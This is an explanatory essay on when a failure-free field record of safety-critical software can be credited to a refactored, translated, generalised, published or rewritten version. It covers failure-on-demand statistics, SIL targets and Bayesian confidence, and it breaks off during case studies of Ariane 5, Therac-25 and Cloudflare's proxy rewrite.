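# When field validation of a safety system transfers to a reimplementation

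## What counts as a field record, and what counts as a reimplementation?

Safety-critical software is software that can injure people or wreck equipment if it behaves wrongly, such as the software that shuts down chemical reactors, brakes trains or flies aircraft. Engineers judge it partly by how its makers designed and tested it, and partly by how it has behaved in service. A system's field record is the documented history of how much it ran in real use, on what inputs, and how it failed. Owners of software with a long, clean record want to use that record as evidence.

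The software usually changes, though. Programmers tidy the code, move it to a new processor, adapt it for more customers, publish it, or rewrite it from scratch. A reimplementation is new or restructured code that is supposed to do the same job as its predecessor. Here, A is the system that earned the field record, and B is the changed or rewritten system that somebody wants to credit with that record. Whether B deserves any of that credit is a practical question for nuclear protection systems and, more recently, for guard models, which screen the inputs or outputs of another AI system.

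Small changes to software can matter a great deal. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of eleven nuclear regulators and technical bodies, warns in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) that software can be highly sensitive to small coding mistakes, even typing mistakes. It adds that testers of digital systems cannot interpolate between results. A program that handles the inputs 10 and 12 correctly may still crash on 11, whereas a steel beam that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will also hold eleven.

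### Faults, failures and demands

A safety function is a job a system must do to keep a hazard at an accepted level of risk, such as closing a fuel valve when pressure gets too high. Some safety functions work all the time, such as fly-by-wire flight control, while others act only when something goes wrong, such as a chemical plant's protection system (both examples are from Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*). Each time a function of the second kind has to act is called a demand.

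A fault is a defect in the software, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that occurs when an input triggers the fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant as long as it causes no error. A fault can stay dormant for years if the triggering input never occurs. The paper's definition of failure also covers cases where the program follows its specification exactly but the specification is inadequate.

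Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, insist that software does not fail until hardware executes it. A ten-year field record is therefore a record of a compiled program running on a particular kind of machine, and only indirectly of the source code, which is what people usually mean by "the same software".

The operational profile of a system is the list of the kinds of input it meets in use, with how often each occurs. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from that profile. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, build the definition up from the behaviour of a single program. Suppose the program starts every demand from the same internal state, as many shutdown functions do. Then it gets any given input either always right or always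 wrong, and the only chance involved is the chance of which input comes next. In symbols:

pfd = Σ p(d) × w(d)

The sum runs over every possible input d. The factor p(d) is the probability that the next demand has input d, and w(d) is 1 if the program gets d wrong and 0 otherwise. So the pfd is the share of demands whose input the program gets wrong.

Only w depends on the program, while p depends on where the program runs and who uses it, so p can change even if the code doesn't. A pfd therefore depends on both the program and the profile. A shutdown program with a pfd of one in ten thousand at one plant may have a much higher pfd at a neighboring plant.

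IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts safety functions into four grades called safety integrity levels, or SILs. According to the testing and certification company Intertek (2026), the 2010 edition sets the SIL 1 target for a function that seldom has to act at an average pfd between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 requires between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the targets are rates of dangerous failure, and SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. The grade applies to the whole function, including the valve and sensors. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that the software gets the same grade because the function cannot be more reliable than the program that drives it.

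### What a usable record contains

"Ten years in production" gives a length of time. To work out a pfd, or anything like it, an assessor also needs to know which version ran, how often it had to act, on what inputs and in what surroundings, and how anyone would have noticed a failure. (IEC 61508 has rules of its own for software that an owner wants to call proven in use.)

A software change can split a field record between versions. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, point out that when a vendor issues a patch, some users install it and others don't. There are then two programs in the field, each with a shorter record. Schäbe and Braband hold that a component with a fixed bug usually counts as a different component. This rule is harsh because it penalises owners for making repairs, but an assessor probably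 couldn't drop it without examining what the repair changed. A new table of trip limits also makes a new version, because the nuclear regulators' definition of software includes all the data that determine a system's calculations.

The next consideration is the amount of use, which calendar time measures poorly because a safety function that acts on demand may sit idle for years. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, recommend counting execution time because software can't fail when it isn't running. They suggest building usage meters into the product so that customers can report real figures. Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of a function that works only during landing. Counting its experience in flight hours would include all the time it was idle. They make a similar point about the number of copies in use. Of 10,000 copies, perhaps ten are doing work that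 resembles the proposed job, and only those ten contribute to the relevant record.

The inputs are harder to specify. Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have the same distribution as those in the record, and they stress that a similar distribution is not enough. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, where it stops performing its critical function. The supplier's history omits these episodes because nobody regards them as normal operation. If that combination sometimes occurs at a new site, the program will sometimes fail there, even if the inputs otherwise match the record.

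Schäbe and Braband accept similar environments and assumptions that hold approximately. According to the formula above, if two profiles differ on one demand in a thousand, the pfd can differ by as much as one in a thousand. That hardly matters for a SIL 1 claim, but a SIL 3 claim needs a pfd below one in a thousand, so the difference alone can reach the limit. Requiring similar environments is therefore reasonable for modest claims, but stronger claims need environments that are closer to identical.

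A program can also depend on its surroundings in ways nobody has documented. Ladkin and Littlewood describe an assessment in which the developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The program did not need location data, and the developer had tried to avoid any such dependency. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A log of its operation with GPS available would not have shown the dependency, however many hours it covered.

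Last, the record has to include every failure, and most real records are weakest on this point. "No accidents" is a much weaker claim than "no failures". Suppose a faulty sensor reports a temperature spike in a reactor that is actually fine, and the shutdown function doesn't respond as it should. Nobody is hurt, but Ladkin and Littlewood still count this as a failure of the function, and a record that omits it overstates the function's reliability. They also require the log to include failures that another malfunction masked.

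People are not very good at supplying this information. Ferrell and Ferrell note that users stop reporting a problem once they find a workaround, and that some vendors do not ask for reports of problems they already know about. *Software Reliability Evaluation*, from the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), says that manual reporting also suffers from misdiagnosis, especially when a failure is transient or someone repairs the system on the spot. An assessor can tell whether an empty failure log reflects a reliable program or a lack of monitoring only by knowing how the owner looked for failures.

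### Five kinds of change

Avižienis and colleagues use "maintenance" for every modification of a system during its working life, and they treat maintenance as a form of development. Any work on the code can introduce new faults, whatever the work is called, but the name helps identify which parts of the old record may no longer apply. The table gives the typical case for each kind of change.

| Change | Source code | Compiled program | Specification | Inputs | Surrounding safeguards | Responsible organisation |
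|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | New structure | Usually new | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Translation to another language or platform | New, modelled on the old | New | Same | Same, though timing and number formats may differ | Same if the site is the same | Usually the same |
| Generalisation to more users or settings | Larger | New | Wider | Wider, and partly unknown | Different at each site | Same, with less sight of the users |
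| Publication as open source | Same, or minus private parts | New for each adopter who builds it | Same, if published at all | Unknown | Left behind | Each adopter |
| Rewriting from the specification | New | New | Same text | Same | Same | Often a new team |

Refactoring means restructuring code without intending to change what it does. It is sometimes the mildest of the five. The nuclear regulators require a developer who adopts a new compiler version to retest the affected software unless the machine code demonstrably has not changed. By the same reasoning, a refactoring that only renames variables keeps the field record if the compiled program comes out identical, because the same program is still running. If the compiled program differs, its behaviour may have changed even though nobody intended it to. Ladkin and Littlewood report a second-hand story about the Linux kernel, in which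 someone noticed that part of its working memory started out uninitialised and added code to set it to zero. That memory had been the seed for the random-number generator, which stopped working effectively, as did some important kernel functions.

In a translation, the programmers follow the old code but write in a language that may have different rules for rounding numbers and for handling values too large for their storage. A line-by-line translation can look faithful and still behave differently at the extremes, where a shutdown function is most needed. A change of platform may also alter the program's timing.

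Ferrell and Ferrell expect the new setting to use a subset of the functions that the old setting exercised, so that everything the new user relies on has a history. Generalising a program instead adds functions, which bring new faults and have little history of use, as Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome observe in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree in safety related applications*. The old functions also start to receive inputs from customers the original designers never met.

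Publishing a program as open source differs from the other cases because the code may stay exactly the same while nearly everything around it changes. Bishop and colleagues list the defences that engineers put around software they do not fully trust, including wrappers that restrict which features the rest of the system can use and external interlocks that limit the damage from a failure. Suppose the original owner had a wrapper that blocked malformed inputs. The field record then covers only the inputs that got through, and an adopter who runs the program without the wrapper exposes it to inputs outside that record. Each adopter may also use a different compiler, and there may no longer be a single organisation collecting failure reports. However, Bishop and colleagues note that design documents may be available for open-source software, whereas a bought-in product is usually a black box,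 so adopters may be able to examine the design instead of only observing how the program behaves.

Rewriting from the specification discards the old code, so it can lose anything the specification omits. Over years of service, engineers may have adjusted A to cope with a sticky valve or a noisy sensor. If nobody updated the specification, those adjustments exist only in the code, and the new team will build B without them. A's record of coping with these problems is then no reason to think that B will cope with them.

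Real projects combine these kinds of reimplementation. A company that wants to publish an internal tool will usually clean up the code first, remove what ties it to the company's own systems, and add options for outside users. The company is then refactoring, generalising and publishing the tool at once, and each of these puts a different part of the field record in doubt.

### The shutdown program

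In a hypothetical case, a chemicals company runs the same emergency shutdown program on 460 reactors of one design. The program reads the reactor's pressure and closes the feed valve when the pressure passes a limit. Over ten years, it has handled about 4,600 demands across all the reactors without a failure.

The field record is good. All the reactors have run the same compiled version on the same model of controller from the start. The log holds the sensor readings for every demand, and after each one an engineer checked that the program had acted correctly and in time. A mechanical relief valve backs up the program and works independently of it. If the program had missed a demand, the valve would have opened and left a trace, which has never happened.

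The program is in Pascal, and the company has few engineers left who can maintain it. The owner wants programmers to rewrite it in C, working through the Pascal source routine by routine. The specification, reactors, controllers, pressure limit, relief valves and engineers in charge would stay the same. The owner would like to cite the 4,600 demands in the C program's safety case, the documented argument that the program is safe enough to use.

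What did those 4,600 demands prove about the Pascal program? How much of that proof still applies to the C version, and what new evidence would be needed for the rest?

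## How much does a failure-free record prove about the software that earned it?

A clean record is evidence of a low pfd because a program with a high pfd would probably have failed by now. Suppose that every demand carries the same probability p of failure and that the result of one demand has no effect on the next. The program then has a probability of 1 − p of handling one demand correctly, and its probability of handling n demands in a row is

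(1 − p)^n

With a pfd of 0.001, a program has a 99.9% chance of handling any single demand, but only about a 1% chance of handling 4,600 without a failure. With a higher pfd, the chance is smaller. So either the Pascal shutdown program has a pfd below 0.001, or the chemicals company was lucky enough to get a result that had a chance of about 1% or less. The 4,600 failure-free demands therefore support a pfd below 0.001 at 99% confidence.

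The same reasoning gives the number of demands for any other claim. Let α be the chance of a lucky record that the assessor will tolerate, so that α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and taking logarithms gives, for small p,

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and that of 100 is about 4.6. Ruling out a pfd of 10^-x or worse therefore takes about 3 × 10^x failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10^x at 99%. The last column of the table shows how long the company's 460 reactors, which together have about 460 demands a year, would take to reach the number needed for 99% confidence.

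| Pfd to rule out | Grade with this upper limit | Clean demands for 95% | Clean demands for 99% | Time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 1 year |
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100 years |

The company's record just reaches the SIL 3 limit, and a SIL 4 claim at the same confidence would take another 90 years. For functions in continuous use, the record is measured in hours instead of demands. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and the multipliers 3 and 4.6 stay the same.

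### From past demands to future ones

A 99% confidence level means that a bad program would produce such a good record at most 1% of the time. This differs somewhat from the probability that this particular program is good, which also depends on how plausible a low pfd was beforehand. Bayesian statistics accounts for that with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible pfds before anyone looks at the record and is then updated on the evidence.

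Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian method because it gives a probability for the thing people care about, which is when the next failure will come. For an observer who starts out more or less ignorant, they find that after t₀ clean hours the chance of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so ten clean years give even odds of another ten. The formula for demands is almost the same. If every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely initially, then after n clean demands the probability that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The Pascal program has about a 91% chance of getting through next year's 460 demands. On the record alone, the company should allow for roughly a one in eleven chance that a shutdown will fail in the coming year, which is higher than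 "99% confidence" might suggest.

An assessor can rarely justify one exact prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which updates from the least favourable prior that fits what the assessor can justify. In one calculation, the assessor wants to be about 99% sure that the next 46 demands will pass without failure. With the even prior, this takes 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor instead commits only to the probabilities that the even prior gives to three ranges of pfd (below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000), the same claim takes 46,861.

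Much of this tenfold increase comes from the even prior, which allows only one chance in 10,000 that the pfd is below one in 10,000. That is very sceptical for a carefully built shutdown program, and an assessor with good evidence about the design could justify a more favourable prior. But the calculation still shows that the usual figure of 4,600 depends on more than the record.

### When the arithmetic applies

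Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, explains the mathematics with an urn of white and black balls. Someone draws a ball without looking, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. Each draw has the same chance of producing a black ball, whatever came before. Statisticians call this sequence a Bernoulli process. Its counterpart in continuous time is a Poisson process. For software, each ball stands for a demand, and its colour stands for success or failure. The model allows some inputs to be much more common than others, as long as their frequencies stay fixed.

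Ladkin and Littlewood allow this arithmetic on a field record only if the software's operation forms a Bernoulli or Poisson process, the failure log is complete, and future inputs have the same distribution as past ones.

If a program carries memory from one demand to the next, an earlier demand can affect a later result, which may break the Bernoulli condition. A program that starts every demand from the same state avoids this. Some uses of memory are also harmless. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a function that stores recent temperatures to work out how fast a reactor is heating up. An assessor can treat the whole series of temperatures as a single input, and the part of the program that reacts to it then has no memory of earlier demands.

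Ladkin illustrates failure detection with a blind person who draws the balls and guesses their colours. The resulting record contains no information about the urn, however long it is. Detecting only some failures weakens the evidence less. If the company's engineers had noticed only half of all failures, at random, their clean log would rule out a pfd of 0.002 instead of 0.001. If they had systematically overlooked one type of failure, the log would provide no evidence about that type.

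The maintenance-mode example shows how much a small difference in inputs can raise the pfd. Suppose the software has handled 4,600 demands without a failure, and one demand in 200 at the new site switches it into maintenance mode. The pfd there is at least 0.005, five times the limit that the record seemed to establish, even though 99.5% of the demands are of the same kind as before.

### A hundred million clean hours

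Ladkin and Littlewood apply these conditions to a case that assessors often meet. A client wants to run SIL 3 software on a real-time operating system, which is designed to respond within fixed time limits. The relevant function runs continuously, and the client has detailed logs of about 10^8 hours in which it never failed. SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10^7 hours. Demonstrating that rate at 99% confidence takes 4.6 × 10^7 failure-free hours, less than half of what the client has logged.

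It is hard to say what counts as one draw from the urn for an operating system, because its response to an input can depend on everything that has happened since it started. The only plausible unit is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, and the input to that run is every piece of data the system received, in order and with its relative timing. Such a sequence will almost certainly never occur twice, so the logs cover a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, each seen once. Even whole runs may not be independent, because the uncleared memory that seeds Linux's random-number generator carries over from one run to the next.

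Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the client's figures would be valid only if exactly this scattering of sequences occurred again in future use, and they cannot see how anyone could show that. Taken literally, this condition is too strict. A pollster does not have to interview the same people twice, as long as both samples come at random from the same population. The client would still have to show that the new application draws its sequences from the same population as the old applications did. With inputs this long and varied, it is hard to see how anyone could describe either population well enough to compare them. The 10^8 hours are good evidence that the operating system worked for its previous users, but they do not establish a failure rate for the next user.

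### A more permissive argument

Schäbe and Braband derive the Poisson process without assuming that the software's past has no effect on its later failures. They model each fault as having its own series of failures, which occur when outside events trigger that fault. The gaps between one fault's failures can follow almost any pattern. They then apply a theorem that Bronius Grigelionis published in 1963. If the series are independent, each rarely produces a failure in any given period, and their average rates add up to a steady total λ, then the combined series of failures approaches a Poisson process with rate λ as the number of series grows.

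Schäbe and Braband compare this to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent influences tends towards a bell curve whatever each influence looks like individually. It would be enough for an assessor to show that outside events trigger the faults at random and independently, that each fault rarely causes a failure, that conditions stay steady, and that the system restarts and continues after a failure. The assessor would not also have to prove that the software is stateless.

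This argument reasonably answers the worry about memory and explains why Poisson models often work for complicated systems. It helps less when a program has only one or two faults left, because the theorem concerns the sum of many small contributions. It also fails if one event, such as a power dip, triggers several faults together. The environment must also be representative of future use, so the operating-system client would still have to compare the old application with the new one.

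The need for steady conditions also explains Schäbe and Braband's rule that a component usually counts as a different component after a bug in it is fixed. The repair changes the failure rate, so the hours before and after it don't belong to a single process with one λ. Under this rule, the count of failure-free demands restarts at zero after each repair.

Starting again from zero after a repair can be too generous to the software. Salako and Muhammad recall a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright about a program that fails during a test of fixed length. Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair made no difference. With the even prior, the claim that requires 4,602 demands without a failure requires 9,229 if there is one failure. If that failure came on demand 100, an owner who started again from zero could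 stop at demand 4,702, after about half as many demands.

For a long field record, the comparison can go the other way. An owner with 20,000 demands and one failure has already passed 9,229 and could make the claim for the repaired program before it had handled any demands. That is safe only if the repair did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can raise the failure rate by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time. A careful assessor could therefore apply both rules, requiring enough demands in total and enough since the last change.

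### When successes come in clusters

Assuming that demands are independent is convenient, but the assumption is hard to check. A failure may corrupt a program's memory and make the next failure more likely. A plant may also drift into unusual conditions and stay there, so that difficult inputs arrive together. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao work out how an assessor's doubt about independence affects a reliability assessment.

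One model uses two numbers, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the probability that a failure follows a failure. If the two are equal, the demands are independent. If the second is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. With independent demands, a program with a pfd of 0.001 has a 1% chance of getting through 4,600 of them without a failure. If half of all failures are immediately followed by another, the chance rises to about 10%. In the extreme case, every demand repeats the result of the one before, so 4,600 demands provide no more evidence than one, and the program has a 99.9% chance of a clean record of any length.

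Salako and Zhao next consider an assessor who thinks that independence is likely but allows a 5% probability that results cluster. They compute the lowest confidence, consistent with the assessor's beliefs, that the pfd is below one in 10,000. This confidence at first rises with each clean test, much as it would under independence, then levels off and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean run is hard to explain by an ordinary low pfd, but easy to explain if every test was too easy or the checking procedure misses failures.

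Confidence does not collapse in this way if the program might contain no faults. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao examine a nuclear protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it is fault-free. A fault-free program would produce a long clean run, so the lowest justifiable confidence rises towards a ceiling as clean tests accumulate. Their formula puts the ceiling at about 93% if the assessor also gives clustering a 5% probability. More clean tests cannot raise confidence above that, because a fault-free program and a perfectly clustered set of tests would give identical results.

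The fall towards zero comes from a worst case in which each result repeats the last, which an assessor can often find reasons to reject. The shutdown program runs on 460 separate controllers, so a failure at one reactor cannot corrupt the memory of another. Easy demands are a more realistic concern. If the pressure rose slowly on all 4,600 occasions, the record would be weak evidence of how the program copes with a sudden surge. The company's log contains the sensor readings for every demand, so an assessor can check how quickly the pressure rose.

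### Why operation cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far more reliable than the shutdown program. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that airliners have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, they point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying roughly 10^8 hours over 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10^-9 per hour takes 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, which is the lifetime flying time of 30 such fleets.

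Testing on the ground is no quicker. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so one copy under test would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

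Strong prior beliefs can reduce the amount of testing needed, but then the conclusion comes mostly from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million more. In one of their examples, the observer has to believe before the test that the chance is 46%, so the test raises it by four percentage points.

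A good development method does not justify such strong confidence either. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program on all n occasions so far, an observer with no other information should give it a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) of succeeding again. After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next program will fall short is about 8%. Even that is a favorable estimate, because it assumes someone has established that the first ten programs were reliable enough.

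Engineers often deal with unreliable hardware by installing several copies. The software equivalent is for three teams to write separate versions of a program and for the system to act on the majority result. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, however, so the versions' failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in 10^12 executions. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict.

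Testing also can't show that a particular set of versions is an exception. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 10^5 hours, so that independent versions would fail together about once in 10^10 hours. If the versions actually failed together once in 10^7 hours, a hundred-year test would still probably reveal no joint failures, and the engineers would conclude that their system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

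Systems that seldom have to act are easier to test, because engineers can simulate years of demands in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets even the aircraft requirement. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip. The shutdown program is closer to the system with one input a month. If a simulated demand took one minute, the company could run the 46,000 demands for a SIL 4 claim in about 32 days, instead of waiting a century.

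In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier argument and accept that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. They also deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important than the statistics. For the shutdown program, the company would have to show that its simulator reproduces the pressure changes of a real reactor, and that its method of checking the results would detect a wrong response.

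## What has happened when proven software was reused or rewritten?

Statistics can describe what a record proves about A, but an assessor can't use them to identify which differences between A and B will matter. Past failures are more helpful, because investigators often worked out exactly what had changed. The four cases below come from a rocket, a radiotherapy machine, an internet company and a desktop operating system. They can't show how often reuse goes wrong, because people rarely publish inquiries into successful rewrites.

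### Ariane 5: old code on a new trajectory

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which calculates the rocket's orientation and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby. Their software was practically the same as on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

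Before launch, each unit has to align itself by finding the vertical and north while the rocket stands still. The alignment function serves no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team restart a countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but its engineers kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumes they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

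The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. The software then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded this limit, and the conversion caused an error that the code did not handle.

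The error occurred about ten seconds before the alignment function would have switched itself off. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then had no working unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters tore loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

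Engineers had considered this kind of error years before. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80% and partly because they believed those variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Inquiry Board found that they were right about horizontal bias on Ariane 4, because that rocket's trajectory could not push the value past the limit.

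The software would have failed on these inputs on either rocket, so w in the pfd formula was 1 for both. The probability p of these inputs was zero on Ariane 4 and close to 1 on Ariane 5. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

The record was also fairly short. Schäbe and Braband credit the component with 116 error-free Ariane 4 missions, but that total includes launches up to 2003. Only flights before June 1996 could have supported the decision to reuse it. If the launches were spread evenly from 1988 onwards, about 60 had taken place by then. Sixty clean flights rule out a failure probability above 5% per flight at 95% confidence. The alignment function had run for only about 40 seconds of each flight, or 40 minutes in total. More flights would not have revealed the failure, since an Ariane 4 could never have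 produced the velocity that caused it.

According to the Inquiry Board, the supplier could have exposed the failure on the ground by feeding simulated acceleration signals into the unit while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran such a test, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The project had also planned to include real units in its simulations of the whole flight, which would have exposed the failure too. In 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The Board accepted that the reasons for this decision were technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation.

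The Board recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off. The function had no purpose on the new rocket but could still destroy it, so leaving the working code alone was risky, even though that usually seems the cautious choice.

### Therac-25: the missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. A hospital physicist estimated that the first patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical treatment is about 200. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

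The Therac-25's two predecessors, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, were older accelerators to which the manufacturers had added a computer for convenience. Their hardware could run without the computer and kept its own interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks. A single programmer developed its software from the Therac-6 program, keeping that program's structure and some of its routines. The software also used some Therac-20 routines, apparently without the knowledge of AECL's quality assurance manager.

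The interlocks mattered because the machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current, because a metal target converts the electrons into X-rays and a filter absorbs much of the output. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the stronger beam comes on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient receives an enormous dose. Manufacturers traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 many of the checks were in software.

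The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators later linked to Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner explain that nobody was injured by the error in the Therac-20 because its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Nobody recognised the error in that machine until after the Therac-25 accidents. If, for example, a software error would cause an overdose once in 10,000 treatments and the interlocks stopped 99.9% of these, patients would suffer one overdose in ten million treatments, and the program would appear to be excellent. Removing the interlocks would make overdoses a thousand times as frequent with the same code.

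The Therac-20's accident record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together. To learn about the software alone, someone would have had to log each time an interlock intervened and find out why.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out any remaining software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. The analysis assigned a probability of 10^-11 to the computer selecting the wrong energy, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. Supporting that figure from experience at 95% confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

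The Therac-25's own record before the accidents was much smaller. Schäbe and Braband assume that the 11 machines ran for a combined 20 years, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, or 100,000 treatments. They place half of these before the first accident and call them "50,000 flawless operating hours", well below the 300,000 hours they give as the minimum for SIL 1.

However, 50,000 is the number of treatments, not hours. Ten machine-years of eight-hour days would be about 20,000 hours, so measuring in hours strengthens their conclusion. Treatments should not be counted as demands, because a check on the turntable protects the patient only when the turntable is in the wrong place, and there is no count of how often that happened. Counting every treatment as a demand would wrongly reverse the conclusion, since 50,000 clean demands are more than the 46,000 needed for a SIL 4 claim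 at 99% confidence.

Even 20,000 hours overstates the evidence that the machine was safe, because the way people used it changed. Schäbe and Braband note that one of the faults caused a failure only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. Early use would therefore have been safer than later use, even with identical software.

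AECL also reported incidents poorly. In February 1986, it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, had led it to recall the machines seven months earlier. AECL had blamed the Hamilton overdose on a small switch, but its engineers could not reproduce the failure. After modifying the switch, it said that its hazard analysis showed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose, and four more overdoses followed.

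AECL eventually added hardware protection, including a circuit that stops the beam after one dangerous pulse. According to Leveson and Turner, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration said the agency couldn't be certain that all the software errors were gone, but was confident that the new hardware and software features would prevent catastrophic results. This claim is easier to defend than the one AECL had made about its software. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, and that rewriting old software with a simpler design may often be safer than reusing it.

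### Cloudflare: two proxies and one bad file

Cloudflare runs a network that handles traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2025, it was replacing the network's central proxy, the program that every request passes through. The old version, FL, used the nginx web server and the Lua programming language. The new version, FL2, is written in Rust, which Cloudflare chose partly because it rules out whole classes of memory errors. According to the company's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Cloudflare Raves About Performance Gains After Rust Rewrite*, more than 100 engineers worked on the project. They tested FL2 extensively, began sending customer traffic through it in early 2025, and kept a procedure for falling back to FL.

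Both versions of the proxy were carrying live traffic on 18 November 2025, when they received the same faulty file (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to give each request a score, which customers use to decide which bots to block. The file lists the features of a request that the model should consider, and Cloudflare generates a new one every five minutes. That morning, a change to database permissions caused the query behind the file to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the faulty one listed more than 200, the maximum for which the bot-scoring system had reserved memory.

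In FL2, the code that checked the limit returned an error. The calling code could not handle the error, so the program stopped processing the request and the visitor saw an error page. FL kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore turned away many real people, while customers who did not use them noticed nothing.

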